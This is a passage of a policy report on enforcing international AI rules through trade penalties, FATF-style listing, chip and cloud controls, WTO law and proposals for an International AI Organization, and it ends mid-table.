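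Earlier studies disagree too. Kudrle found little systematic effect on tax havens, whereas Collin, Cook and Soramaki found that other countries sent 7 to 10 percent fewer payments to countries on the list. The penalty is probably real, but the IMF paper's 7.6 percent is not a settled estimate of its size.

### What the pressure has achieved

Countries have changed their laws. According to FATF (2022), 76 percent had satisfactorily implemented the 40 Recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012. The FATF credits its evaluations and follow-up, and the threat of listing presumably helped. The comparison is rough because assessors had evaluated only 120 of 205 jurisdictions in the current round, which began after 2012.

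Practice improved much less. Of the countries assessed, 52 percent had adequate laws on revealing who really owns a company, but only 9 percent applied them effectively. Only 10 percent supervised banks and other businesses effectively, and 97 percent scored low or moderate on preventing money laundering in the private sector. The FATF itself complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach. This is much what Downs and colleagues would predict, since passing a law is usually far easier than prosecuting people who have money and influence.

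Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. They also cite work by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap such countries in cycles of superficial compliance, and by De Koker and colleagues, who associate listing with less development aid. Over 80 percent of FATF members showed a good understanding of their money-laundering risks, compared with 19 percent of the countries that belong only to regional bodies. Some of those countries are probably unable rather than unwilling to comply, and a penalty that drives away aid and investment could make compliance harder for them.

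There is also little evidence that the pressure reduces crime. The FATF reports that money-laundering investigations and prosecutions are still rare in most countries, and that governments recover a tiny fraction of criminal proceeds. Lagarda and Verastegui note that their results concern pressure on formal finance, not the amount of laundering. Kida and Paetzold found a slight rise in unrecorded flows around the time of listing, which suggests that some money moved to informal channels, where it is harder to trace. The FATF has responded by giving effectiveness more weight in its fifth round of evaluations, which began in late 2025.

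### Which treaties achieve their aims

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022), the largest attempt to compare treaties across subjects, supports the use of penalties, with some important qualifications. Hoffman and colleagues searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

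The team converted the results to a common statistical scale so that they could combine studies of outcomes as different as child labour and migration. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. In those five fields, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design feature associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports no such association for complaint procedures, oversight or transparency.

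That weakens the hope that audits alone will make states comply, but it does not show that adding a trade penalty to a safety treaty will make the treaty work. Trade and finance treaties succeeded with or without enforcement mechanisms, perhaps because members profit from following the rules. States would not profit in the same way from following a costly AI safety rule.

The sample is also small and uneven. Researchers have evaluated only a few of the more than 250,000 treaties governments have made well enough to judge their effects. States choose which treaties to join, so those that join may already differ from those that don't. Poirier and Hoffman accept that some treaties may look ineffective because nobody has studied them rigorously enough. Averages can also hide individual successes. Maritime treaties showed no measurable effect as a group, but tanker owners installed the equipment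 that MARPOL required.

The timing of the effects is harder to interpret. Studies that measured change from signing found larger effects than those that measured it from ratification, and those that measured it from a treaty's entry into force found none. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiation itself may persuade governments. Governments may also have already decided to change by the time they sign, in which case the effects attributed to the treaty come from that earlier decision.

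### AI models that cross no customs post

Airliners, ships and bank payments all pass through a place where someone can stop them, but an AI model may not. Its weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in files, and some developers publish those files for anyone to download. A company can then run the "open-weight" model on its own computers without dealing with the developer again.

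A joint report by two US House committees in November 2026 described how common this has become. Airbnb used customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and ran them on servers in the United States. The food delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or had paid one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

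If the United States had agreed to admit AI products only from certified states, and China had not been certified, customs officers would have had no shipment to stop and banks no payment to block. The Chinese developers would not have lost any revenue from these two companies under a ban, since they were receiving none. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which co-wrote the report, points out that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, after which even the company using it may not know where it came from.

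Both committees have Republican chairs, treat Chinese technology as a strategic threat, and want the government to support American alternatives, so they are not neutral. But their evidence about how companies obtain the models comes largely from the companies, and it shows why border controls would miss the models.

A government could still regulate the users. The committees' 12 recommendations include a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). This resembles how governments make banks check their customers. These rules would probably work fairly well on large companies, which have lawyers and want government contracts.

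A ban on uncertified models would also hurt companies in the country that imposes it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. The longer companies rely on uncertified models, the more they will lose from a ban, and the harder they will lobby against it. Chinese developers may eventually have more to lose as well. The committee says some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and developers that start charging would have revenue that a ban could reduce.

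No such rule would stop a criminal from using an uncertified model. In September and October 2026, someone breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Market exclusion can influence lawful business, but it cannot contain a dangerous open-weight model after its release.

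Models that stay on a developer's servers are easier to control than open-weight models. Users reach them over the internet, so the developer can close accounts, and a government can order internet providers to block the service or banks to stop payments. Users can still evade these barriers. Federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American frontier models and reproduce their abilities. But the American developers could at least examine traffic and close accounts, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do.

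### Chips and cloud computing

Computing power is a better checkpoint because a few companies control its supply. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips are expensive physical objects, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Like a tanker's ballast tanks, they are much easier to check than behaviour that leaves no visible trace.

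The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Chinese AI developer Zhipu is also on the US Entity List of foreign organisations that American exporters generally need a licence to supply. In September 2026 an American developer nevertheless reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The developer put it at about the level of Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US standards agency NIST identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

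After almost four years of chip controls, a Chinese developer had come within about five months of an American model in one dangerous area. The controls may still have slowed China's developers, but nobody can observe how far they would have got with unlimited chips. The House committee mentions subsidised computing power but attributes much of their progress to copying the outputs of American models, which shows that controls on one input leave other routes open.

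These controls are a poor test of conditional market access because China has had no way to earn advanced chips by adopting AI safety standards. By contrast, a country can leave the grey list by fixing its financial controls, and a Category 2 regulator can regain its rating. The closest offer was a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025, which capped chip exports to most countries but allowed more to governments that aligned their export controls and security with America's. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May, before most of it had taken effect.

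In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. That decision may have made commercial sense, but it weakens any future threat to withhold chips until a state meets a safety standard. A supplier's government also loses export income when it carries out such a threat, much as an adopter in the ten-state example loses trade by excluding outsiders.

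Cloud companies have more lasting control than chip sellers because they can end a customer's access at any time, while a chip keeps working after its sale. They also know who is paying and roughly how much computing power each customer uses. An AI body could ask them to refuse large training runs for customers in uncertified states, much as banks apply extra checks to payments from countries on FATF lists. This would probably have the same side effect. If checking customers in a small country cost more than their business was worth, cloud companies might drop the whole country, including its hospitals and universities.

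Withholding chips or cloud access would do little once a model's weights were public, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. This leverage therefore has to work before or during training. It would also affect states very unevenly, because the United States and a few allies control most of the supply, so nobody could easily cut them off, and China is building its own chip industry.

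The leverage would be strongest over countries with no frontier developers, which depend on foreign chips and cloud services. Those countries are also the least likely to train a dangerous model at present. Persuading them to adopt common rules would still have some value, because developers would have fewer places to move to escape stricter rules elsewhere.

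## The WTO as a model and as a legal limit

WTO members can bring cases against one another before independent panels. The IMO has no comparable procedure, and ICAO's Council can hear disputes between states but rarely does. The WTO is therefore a model for enforcing AI rules, but it could also hinder their enforcement through import bans, because a country that lost foreign customers for not adopting common AI standards could bring a case there.

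### From complaint to retaliation

A WTO case starts with consultations between the two governments. If these fail, a panel hears the case, and either side can appeal to the Appellate Body, which can uphold, modify or reverse the panel's legal interpretation, according to Murrill's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*. The ruling becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser does not comply within a reasonable time, the winner can get permission to retaliate by withdrawing trade benefits of equal value.

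A dispute over tinned fish shows the system working well. In 1989 the European Communities (EC), now part of the EU, reserved the name "sardines" for one species, found mainly in European waters. Peru wanted to sell a related Pacific species as a kind of sardine. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes voluntary food standards for two UN agencies, allowed this if the label also named the country, region or species.

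Peru requested consultations in March 2001 and won before a panel in May 2002. The panel found too little evidence for the EC's argument that European shoppers would take "sardines" to mean only the European fish. The Appellate Body upheld the main finding that September. The EC then changed its rule, and in July 2003 the two sides reported a settlement that let Peru use the word "sardines" together with the scientific name of its fish. The case took 28 months, and Peru never had to retaliate.

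The EC had little to lose by giving way on a label, but it was much more stubborn about its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. After it lost that case in 1998 and kept the ban, arbitrators let the United States retaliate against $116.8 million of European exports a year. The United States put 100 percent duties on products such as Roquefort cheese, and the EC still kept the ban. A government that valued an AI model highly enough might also accept retaliation rather than comply.

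Non-compliance can also last for decades. In 2006 the EU lost a case over delays in approving genetically modified crops, and twenty years later it was still reporting to members on its approvals (EEAS, *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*, 2026). WTO remedies apply only to future conduct, so a member that breaks a rule for five years and then complies owes nothing for those years. This would be a serious weakness in an AI treaty, because a single release of a dangerous model could do most of its harm before a panel met.

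### Why members stay in

Members put up with adverse rulings largely because they would lose so much by leaving. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a member that lowers a tariff for one country must generally lower it for all other members. About 72 percent of world trade in goods still takes place on these terms, according to the Xinhua report *世贸组织报告* (Jiao, 2026). A small country that left would lose guaranteed access to 165 other markets, while each remaining member would lose guaranteed access only to that country's market.

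The WTO's founders required governments joining in 1995 to accept nearly all of its agreements as a single package, so developing countries that disliked the patent rules accepted them to get better access to foreign markets for their textiles and farm goods. The package also gives a government that wins a dispute more ways to retaliate, because it can sometimes suspend benefits under one agreement in response to a breach of another.

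An AI body would struggle to reproduce this bargain with safety rules alone. A country can retaliate against another's tariff increase by raising its own tariffs, but if its neighbour licenses an unsafe model, it gains no protection by licensing one too. The body would have to offer or withdraw something else that members value, such as trade or access to chips.

### What happened when appeals stopped

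The WTO's court-like system also depended on members continuing to appoint its judges. Each appeal needs three of the seven Appellate Body members. The United States refused to fill vacancies, as *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* (2020) describes, and only one member remained after two terms expired on 10 December 2019. According to METI, Japan's trade ministry, the United States complained that the body missed its 90-day deadline, let members finish cases after their terms had ended, gave opinions on issues it did not need to decide, reviewed members' domestic law and treated its past rulings as precedents.

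Panels still hear cases, but their reports cannot become binding while an appeal is pending. The loser can therefore appeal "into the void" and avoid the ruling and any authorised retaliation, as *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains. The WTO counted 25 disputes with pending appeals at the end of 2022. By April 2025, 32 rulings were in this position, according to Wikipedia's *Appellate Body*.

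The United States made another appeal into the void in February 2026, after a panel ruled against tax credits that rewarded companies for using American-made components (Naidu, *Into the Void*, 2026). Other countries do the same. The EU complained that Indonesia had appealed into the void against a ruling on its raw materials exports, although the EU had offered alternative appeal arrangements (EEAS, *EU STATEMENTS AT THE DISPUTE SETTLEMENT BODY MEETING, 24 February 2026*, 2026).

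Some members have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which began in 2020. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear appeals between participants. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the MPIA to 62 members, which account for 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The EU, China, Japan and Britain belong, but the United States does not. The share of trade overstates the arrangement's reach, because the MPIA covers a dispute only when both sides have joined.

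Attempts to repair the original system have so far failed. According to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), members missed the 2024 deadline they set in 2022 for reforming dispute settlement, and their ministers reached no meaningful outcome on wider reform at Yaoundé in March 2026. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) suggests that, for now, members are mostly continuing the discussion until politics allows real progress.

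On 24 November 2026 Colombia proposed, for the 102nd time and on behalf of 132 members, that the WTO start filling the vacancies. The United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). At least 70 of the 132 had not joined the MPIA by September, so more members support binding appeals than are willing to accept them without the United States.

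Governments still bring disputes to the WTO. They filed 13 new cases in 2025, the most since 2019, and six of them concerned the Trump administration's tariffs, according to IELP Blog's *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026). A favourable panel report can still strengthen a government's position in negotiations. In July 2026 China won a case against Türkiye over restrictions on electric vehicles, and the two countries have since asked WTO members to delay adopting the report while China and Türkiye seek a settlement.

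An AI body could avoid the WTO's appointments problem by filling vacancies by majority vote, or automatically if members failed to agree. The IMO's tacit acceptance procedure is similar, because amendments take effect unless enough states object. But even an Appellate Body with all its seats filled could not have made the United States comply with rulings it considered illegitimate.

### What an international standard is worth

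Peru won the sardines case under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which gives legal weight to voluntary standards. A member that sets compulsory technical rules for a product must base them on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the member's purpose. If the rules follow the standard and serve a recognised aim, such as safety or national security, panels presume that they are not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A complainant can rebut this presumption, and it does not excuse discrimination.

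Suppose ISO and IEC published a standard test of whether an AI-controlled factory robot stops when a person approaches. A country that made the test compulsory for all robots would be fairly safe from challenge. If it instead required a different test that only its own manufacturers could easily run, an exporting country could complain. Under the sardines ruling, the exporter would have to show that the international test was good enough for the importer's purpose.

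The effect could be large, since a voluntary document would become the starting point for regulation in 166 economies. But management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 are a poor fit, because the TBT Agreement covers products and the processes used to make them. A weak international standard might also expose stricter national rules to complaints, though a government could answer that the standard does not provide the level of protection it wants.

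The standard must also come from a body that is open to at least all WTO members. In 2012, in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the Appellate Body refused to count the rules of a dolphin conservation agreement as an international standard, because new countries could join only by invitation. Frontier AI standards from a closed group of like-minded governments, the route that Fort rated as quickest, would therefore bring no presumption in their favour. An AI body could, however, adopt standards by vote, because the Appellate Body rejected the EC's argument that only standards adopted by consensus should count.

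### AI supplied as a service

A hospital that buys a foreign scanner with built-in AI imports a good. If it sends its images to a model on a server abroad, it probably imports a service, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies instead of the TBT Agreement. Much AI trade takes this second form. WTO members have never settled how to classify a downloaded file, so it is less clear which agreement covers open-weight models.

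The GATS is looser in some respects. Members must generally treat services from all other members alike, but they promise open markets and equal treatment with domestic firms only in the sectors they have listed. Most of these lists date from the 1990s and do not mention AI. The GATS also has no equivalent to the TBT Agreement's general presumption in favour of rules that follow international standards.

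Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trade law's coverage of AI is debatable, but they assume that it does apply, citing earlier rulings on new technologies. They are probably right. In a case about Chinese restrictions on foreign media, the Appellate Body held that China's promise to open up the distribution of sound recordings included distribution over the internet. An old commitment on computer services could cover a chatbot in the same way.

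An online gambling case shows what this might mean for a ban. Antigua and Barbuda complained that American laws stopped its companies from taking bets over the internet. In 2005 the Appellate Body ruled that a complete ban amounts to a quota of zero, which breaks a promise of market access. It accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to domestic companies taking remote bets on horse races.

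Arbitrators later allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending American intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year, because taxing American imports would mostly have hurt Antiguans. The United States did not open its market. A small state harmed by an AI ban could similarly win its case and gain little from it.

Ministers at Yaoundé also failed to extend a 1998 ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, including software, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). A member could now try to tax uncertified AI products delivered online, but it would have to detect them, and taxing only those from certain countries could still be discrimination.

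The WTO has so far studied AI more than it has regulated it, and no WTO agreement deals specifically with AI. In its main annual report for 2025, it estimated that, with the right policies, AI could raise the value of world trade by almost 40 percent by 2040. It also found that restrictions on trade in AI-related goods rose from 130 in 2012 to nearly 500 in 2024. The WTO has since credited the growth of AI with helping trade withstand conflict in the Middle East and other disruptions, according to Law360's *Global Trade More Resilient Than Expected In 2026, WTO Says* (2026).

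### Would a ban on uncertified AI be lawful?

Trager and colleagues want states to refuse goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states. In a legal appendix, they conclude that such restrictions are at first sight compatible with trade law. The relevant exceptions exist, but the appendix makes them look easier to use than they are.

A ban on uncertified AI would need an exception because it would break the WTO's basic rules against discrimination and import bans. MLex's *China welcomes WTO ruling against Turkey's EV import restrictions* (2026) reports that a panel found Turkey's extra tariffs and import licences for Chinese vehicles breached the non-discrimination rules. The AI ban would not name any country, but customs officers might have to admit one medical device and refuse an identical one because its developer was based in a different state.

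The most obvious defence is that the ban is necessary to protect human life or health. Panels weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how severely it restricts trade, and then ask whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think that AI's risks easily satisfy the first part of the test. They may well be right, since in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld France's ban on asbestos and held that governments may rely on respected minority scientific opinion.

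It is harder to prove that a ban contributes to its aim, at least for open-weight models that people can download anyway. Testing each product is also an obvious alternative to excluding a whole country. A government could reply that tests miss dangerous abilities and that only a competent local regulator can supervise training. That argument seems strong for frontier models but weak for something like a photo-sorting program.

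The defence is weakest where AI was only used to make the product. If a company designs a wooden toy with the help of an uncertified chatbot, the toy is no more dangerous than any other. Refusing to import it doesn't protect the people who would play with it and only puts pressure on the state that hosts the chatbot's developer. According to the appendix, the exceptions "can arguably also apply to process and production methods".

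The best precedent here is more encouraging than the appendix suggests. From 1989 American law used a jurisdictional certification, banning shrimp imports from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that a conservation exception could cover such a ban, but ruled against the way the United States had applied it.

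The United States had required other countries to adopt essentially its own programme, whatever their conditions. It had given Caribbean countries three years to adapt and others four months, and had negotiated seriously with only some countries. Countries that failed certification received no formal hearing or written reasons. Customs officers refused shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from an uncertified country. The United States then made its rules more flexible and offered to negotiate, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban when Malaysia challenged it.

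An AI certification scheme could copy those corrections by accepting different laws that achieve the same result, giving reasons for its decisions and allowing appeals. It would still face a stricter test than the one under the conservation exception, which does not require a measure to be "necessary". The scheme might also have to admit a careful developer from an uncertified state, perhaps after another state's regulator had tested the developer's models. Admitting such developers would make the ban easier to defend but less effective, since they would have less reason to press their own governments for reform.

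Exempting powerful countries would also be risky. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres, partly because discarded tyres collect water in which disease-carrying mosquitoes breed, but exempted its partners in the trade bloc Mercosur. In 2007 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban could protect health but found the exemption unjustifiable because it had nothing to do with that aim. If members of an AI scheme exempted an uncertified state because its market was too large to give up, they could lose their legal defence for the whole ban.

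### The security exceptions

Governments might prefer to argue that the ban protects national security. Trager and colleagues quote the treaty's wording that nothing prevents a member "from taking any action which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The clause then lists the circumstances in which this applies, including war "or other emergency in international relations" and dealings in arms or in goods that supply a military establishment. Their 2023 appendix cites none of the rulings on these limits.

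| Ruling | Measure | Did the security defence succeed? | Aftermath |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2019 | Russia's limits on the transit of Ukrainian goods | Yes, because relations had been in an emergency since 2014 | Members adopted the report |
| June 2020 | Saudi Arabia's treatment of a Qatari broadcaster's intellectual property | Partly; it did not excuse the failure to prosecute piracy | Saudi Arabia appealed, and the parties later ended the case |
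| December 2022 | American tariffs on steel and aluminium | No, because global overcapacity was not an emergency of the required kind | The United States appealed into the void |
| December 2022 | American rule that goods from Hong Kong carry a "China" label | No, because relations had not deteriorated far enough | The United States appealed into the void |

The 2019 panel held that a government has wide discretion over what it considers necessary, but that a panel can judge for itself whether an emergency exists. A certification scheme would fit this test badly, because it would exclude states for having weak regulators, including friendly ones. The exception would be more useful against a state whose models had already been used in serious cyberattacks, or for controls on chips that supply a foreign army. A further clause covers action that members take to meet their UN Charter duties,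 so a binding Security Council resolution would probably justify the scheme, but any permanent member could veto one.

The United States rejects this reasoning, and its trade office maintains that the WTO has no authority to second-guess a member's response to security threats, Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reported. Hong Kong has answered that it would gladly argue the labelling case on appeal if the United States stopped blocking appointments, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Members Consider China's Request for Panel to Examine Electric Vehicle Measures*. The WTO's annual report lists the growing use of security exceptions among the pressures on the system, according to MLex.

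The legal risk therefore depends heavily on which states are involved. If the United States banned uncertified AI and lost a WTO case over it, it could block the ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body, although the other side might retaliate without WTO authorisation. The EU is less free to block a ruling in a case brought by China, because both belong to the MPIA. USTR's *Definitive Countervailing Duties on New Battery Electric Vehicles from China* records that they have already agreed to use the MPIA for any appeal in their dispute over those duties. A European ban on Chinese AI could therefore lead to a final ruling against the EU and authorised retaliation by China.

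Members could remove most of this uncertainty by granting a waiver. They granted one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme against "conflict diamonds" whose participants refuse to trade rough diamonds with outsiders. They have renewed it several times. But the WTO normally grants waivers by consensus, and few members had much to lose from the diamond scheme. A state that expected an AI ban to hurt its own developers could refuse consent.

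## Two proposals for an International AI Organization

States cannot ban uncertified AI until some body decides which states to certify. Trager and colleagues designed such a body in 2023 and called it the International AI Organization (IAIO). In 2018, the legal scholar Olivia Erdélyi and the computer scientist Judy Goldsmith had proposed an organisation with the same initials but far weaker powers. It would begin as a forum and might gain binding powers later.

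### A forum first

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018) proposed an informal intergovernmental body where governments, companies and academics would meet to write non-binding guidelines and standards. They hoped it would start work before states adopted diverging policies that would be politically hard to undo.

They chose this form by comparing hard and soft law. Hard law is precise and binding, and a third party such as a court can interpret it. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects. They considered six questions and found reasons to start with soft law, but also reasons to expect that states would eventually need harder law.

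| Question | Why start soft | Why harden later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How binding should the rules be? | Nobody can yet foresee AI's problems, and states disagree about them | Violations are hard to detect |
| How much authority should states hand over? | Some uses of AI affect national security | Shifts in power between countries give states reasons to cheat |
| How much should they reveal? | States guard secrets about powerful technologies | Members need information to check compliance |
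| Which costs should they keep low? | States need to agree quickly | Standard procedures save effort in the long run |
| How large a staff do they need? | The body's purpose and membership are unsettled | Binding rules require oversight and a way to settle disputes |
| Are they managing uncertainty or routine? | Members need time to find common ground | Common ground can support formal cooperation |

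Erdélyi and Goldsmith concluded that an organisation able to legislate, settle disputes and enforce its rules would suit AI better, but that states would not yet agree to one. They cite the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which grew into the WTO, as a precedent for strengthening a weaker body over time. That took 47 years, and GATT's members had made binding promises on tariffs from the start, so it is a weak precedent for a forum that only makes recommendations.

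Their plan also does not explain what would lead states to move from soft law to hard law. Discussion can help a government that is unsure what AI rules it wants, but a government that understands the rules and expects to do better without them gains no new reason to comply.

In a revised version of the paper, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) added that a neutral country should host the IAIO, to limit political conflict. They also doubted that the world still needed a new organisation. The OECD, UNESCO, the Global Partnership on AI and a roundtable in Dubai had all taken up AI policy or were about to, and any of them might fill the role. The OECD's AI observatory had an established organisation behind it but would have to find a way to represent countries outside the OECD.

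The chance to act before national policies diverged has largely passed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 127 prohibitions on AI uses. Some jurisdictions, such as Peru, France and Singapore, ban a use outright, while others permit it on conditions. An agreement written for one approach fits the other badly. But the differences come mostly from existing legal systems rather than from different priorities, so a body that judged laws by their results could accept many of them as they are.

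A broad forum may also struggle to agree on priorities. Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that a single global agency could not deal effectively with such varied issues or manage the competing priorities of a divided UN membership. The 2018 IAIO is vulnerable to this criticism because its subjects ranged from political advertising to autonomous weapons. The 2023 IAIO would start with a much narrower subject.

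### What the 2023 organisation would do

Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, limit their IAIO to civilian AI and focus on frontier models that could threaten public safety. Countries could keep their own rules on matters such as privacy, where their values differ.

The organisation would work with national regulators to write minimum standards for AI companies, data centres and the regulators themselves. It would then certify states based on their laws and their ability to enforce them. Certification would probably also depend on results, as in the FATF's tests of effectiveness.

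Members would impose penalties through their own trade laws. They would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states chips, models and other AI products. Trager and colleagues point to the "no undercut" policy of existing export control groups as a way to stop buyers from turning to another member. Under that policy, one member does not supply what another has refused to sell.

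None of this strictly requires a treaty, since each member could pass its own trade law. Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could found the organisation and agree on its first standards, and that their trade policies would give others a reason to join.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith distrust this kind of pressure. They argue that coercion destroys a rule's legitimacy, so changes forced on weaker countries are "at best symbolic and short-lived". The FATF's record partly supports them, since many countries barely applied the laws it wanted. MARPOL's tanker rules are a counterexample, but it is easier to check a ship's ballast tanks than a country's AI regulator.

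### Certificates that depend on enforcement

*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the trade penalty. In the basic version, each member chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified states. In the strong version, a member must write the restrictions into its law before it can get a certificate.

Suppose the IAIO has 20 members and a twenty-first state loses its certificate. Under the basic version, a member that bans the state's products bears the full cost of its ban, while all 20 members benefit from the added pressure. Each member would therefore rather leave the bans to others, and few impose one. Under the strong version, a member that keeps trading with the state can lose its own certificate and face restrictions from the other 19, which would cost it much more than giving up trade with one state.

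The free-rider problem then hinders members that want leniency, since they would have to persuade the others to change the rules.

The clause only partly solves the problem, because somebody still has to withdraw the certificate of a member that fails to enforce. This is easy with one small member, but if six members with large markets all kept trading, the IAIO would have to expel a good part of its membership or ignore the breach.

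Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the strong version would take more political will to launch. They also warn that if a key state left, others might follow until the agreement reverted to the basic version or collapsed. Losing only a few important markets might be enough to cause this.

Suppose, for example, that the member with the largest market leaves the IAIO and closes that market to any state that bans its products. Former members trade freely with one another. Two smaller members, A and B, must each decide whether to stay.

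| | State A | State B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of AI exports sold to the largest market | 40% | 37% |
| Share sold to A | – | 5% |
| Share sold to other members | 35% | 35% |
| Loss from staying when only the largest market has left | 40% | 37% |
| Loss from leaving at that point | 35% | 40% |
| Loss from staying once A has left too | – | 42% |
| Loss from leaving once A has left too | – | 35% |

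State A leaves immediately because it would lose more by staying. State B would have stayed if A had, but it leaves once A does. Under the basic version, both could have kept their certificates and continued trading with the largest market. The strong clause therefore helps the IAIO withstand small defectors but makes it more vulnerable if a large one leaves.

Trager and colleagues defend the clause by saying that similar requirements have worked well in parts of maritime regulation. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because port inspectors turn away individual ships with serious faults, whereas an IAIO member might have to exclude AI products from one of its main trading partners.

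### Licences for models, companies and data centres

As an example of what certified states might have to do, Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence.

- Developers would need one for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP. They would describe the training method, data and hardware to the regulator in advance, and they or a third party would assess the risks. The regulator would check that training took place on the declared hardware, and would control how the developer released the model.
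- AI companies that train models above a certain size would need one for the company itself. To get it, they would have to show that their systems were secure and that they had followed earlier rules.
- Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need one to operate. They would have to account for their chips, refuse computing power to unlicensed companies and projects, and report customers who were training frontier models.

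The chip and computation thresholds are well matched. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40 percent of that, 1,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and reach 10²⁴ in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A data centre just below the chip threshold would need about a month to train a model that required a licence.

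As of late 2026, both figures are far below what frontier developers use. The EU's computation threshold is ten times the proposed one, and dozens of models had passed it by mid-2025. In 2024 the developer xAI was already running a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, a hundred times the proposed chip limit. The gap is probably wider now, but it is hard to measure because developers seldom publish how much computation their newest models used.

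Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast as the H100, so 1,000 of them could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the 29-day run on H100s would cost about $1.4 million. Many start-ups could afford that, so a regulator might have to license dozens of ordinary models to find the few that raised concerns.

A low threshold has the advantage of allowing for improvements in training methods. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 achieves roughly what 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the scale of GPT-4, did in 2023. But models of about that ability have been widely available for years, so they hardly seem to justify a licence now.

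Trager and colleagues expected to adjust the computation threshold as methods improved. They suggested that total computing speed may be a better measure of a data centre than its number of chips, and warned that developers might split a training run between several sites to stay below the limit.

### Monitoring for states that ask for it

The United States and China can probably build capable AI regulators, but many smaller countries cannot. Trager and colleagues propose letting these countries ask the IAIO to inspect their companies. The IAIO would do the technical work, and each government would keep the power to fine a company or stop it from operating.

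This would save a small state the cost of hiring scarce specialists, securing sensitive data and keeping up with changing standards. It could also help the state enter foreign markets sooner, and give other governments more confidence that it applied the same rules they did. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, similarly said that people might trust a lift less if the building's owner had inspected it.

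The service is a good way to help states that are unable to comply, but it gives the IAIO a conflict of interest. The organisation would be certifying a system that relied on its own inspectors, and it might be slow to find fault with them. A separate audit team or occasional checks by another state's regulator would reduce this problem.

States with leading developers might also want to inspect foreign companies themselves, or make international inspection a condition of access to their markets. Trager and colleagues mention both options but expect them to be controversial, and warn that extra national demands could make an IAIO certificate less valuable.

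### Who would run it

Powerful states may not join an organisation they cannot influence, and weaker states may not accept one that ignores them. Trager and colleagues describe several ways to give powerful states more say.

| Option | How it works | Likely difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
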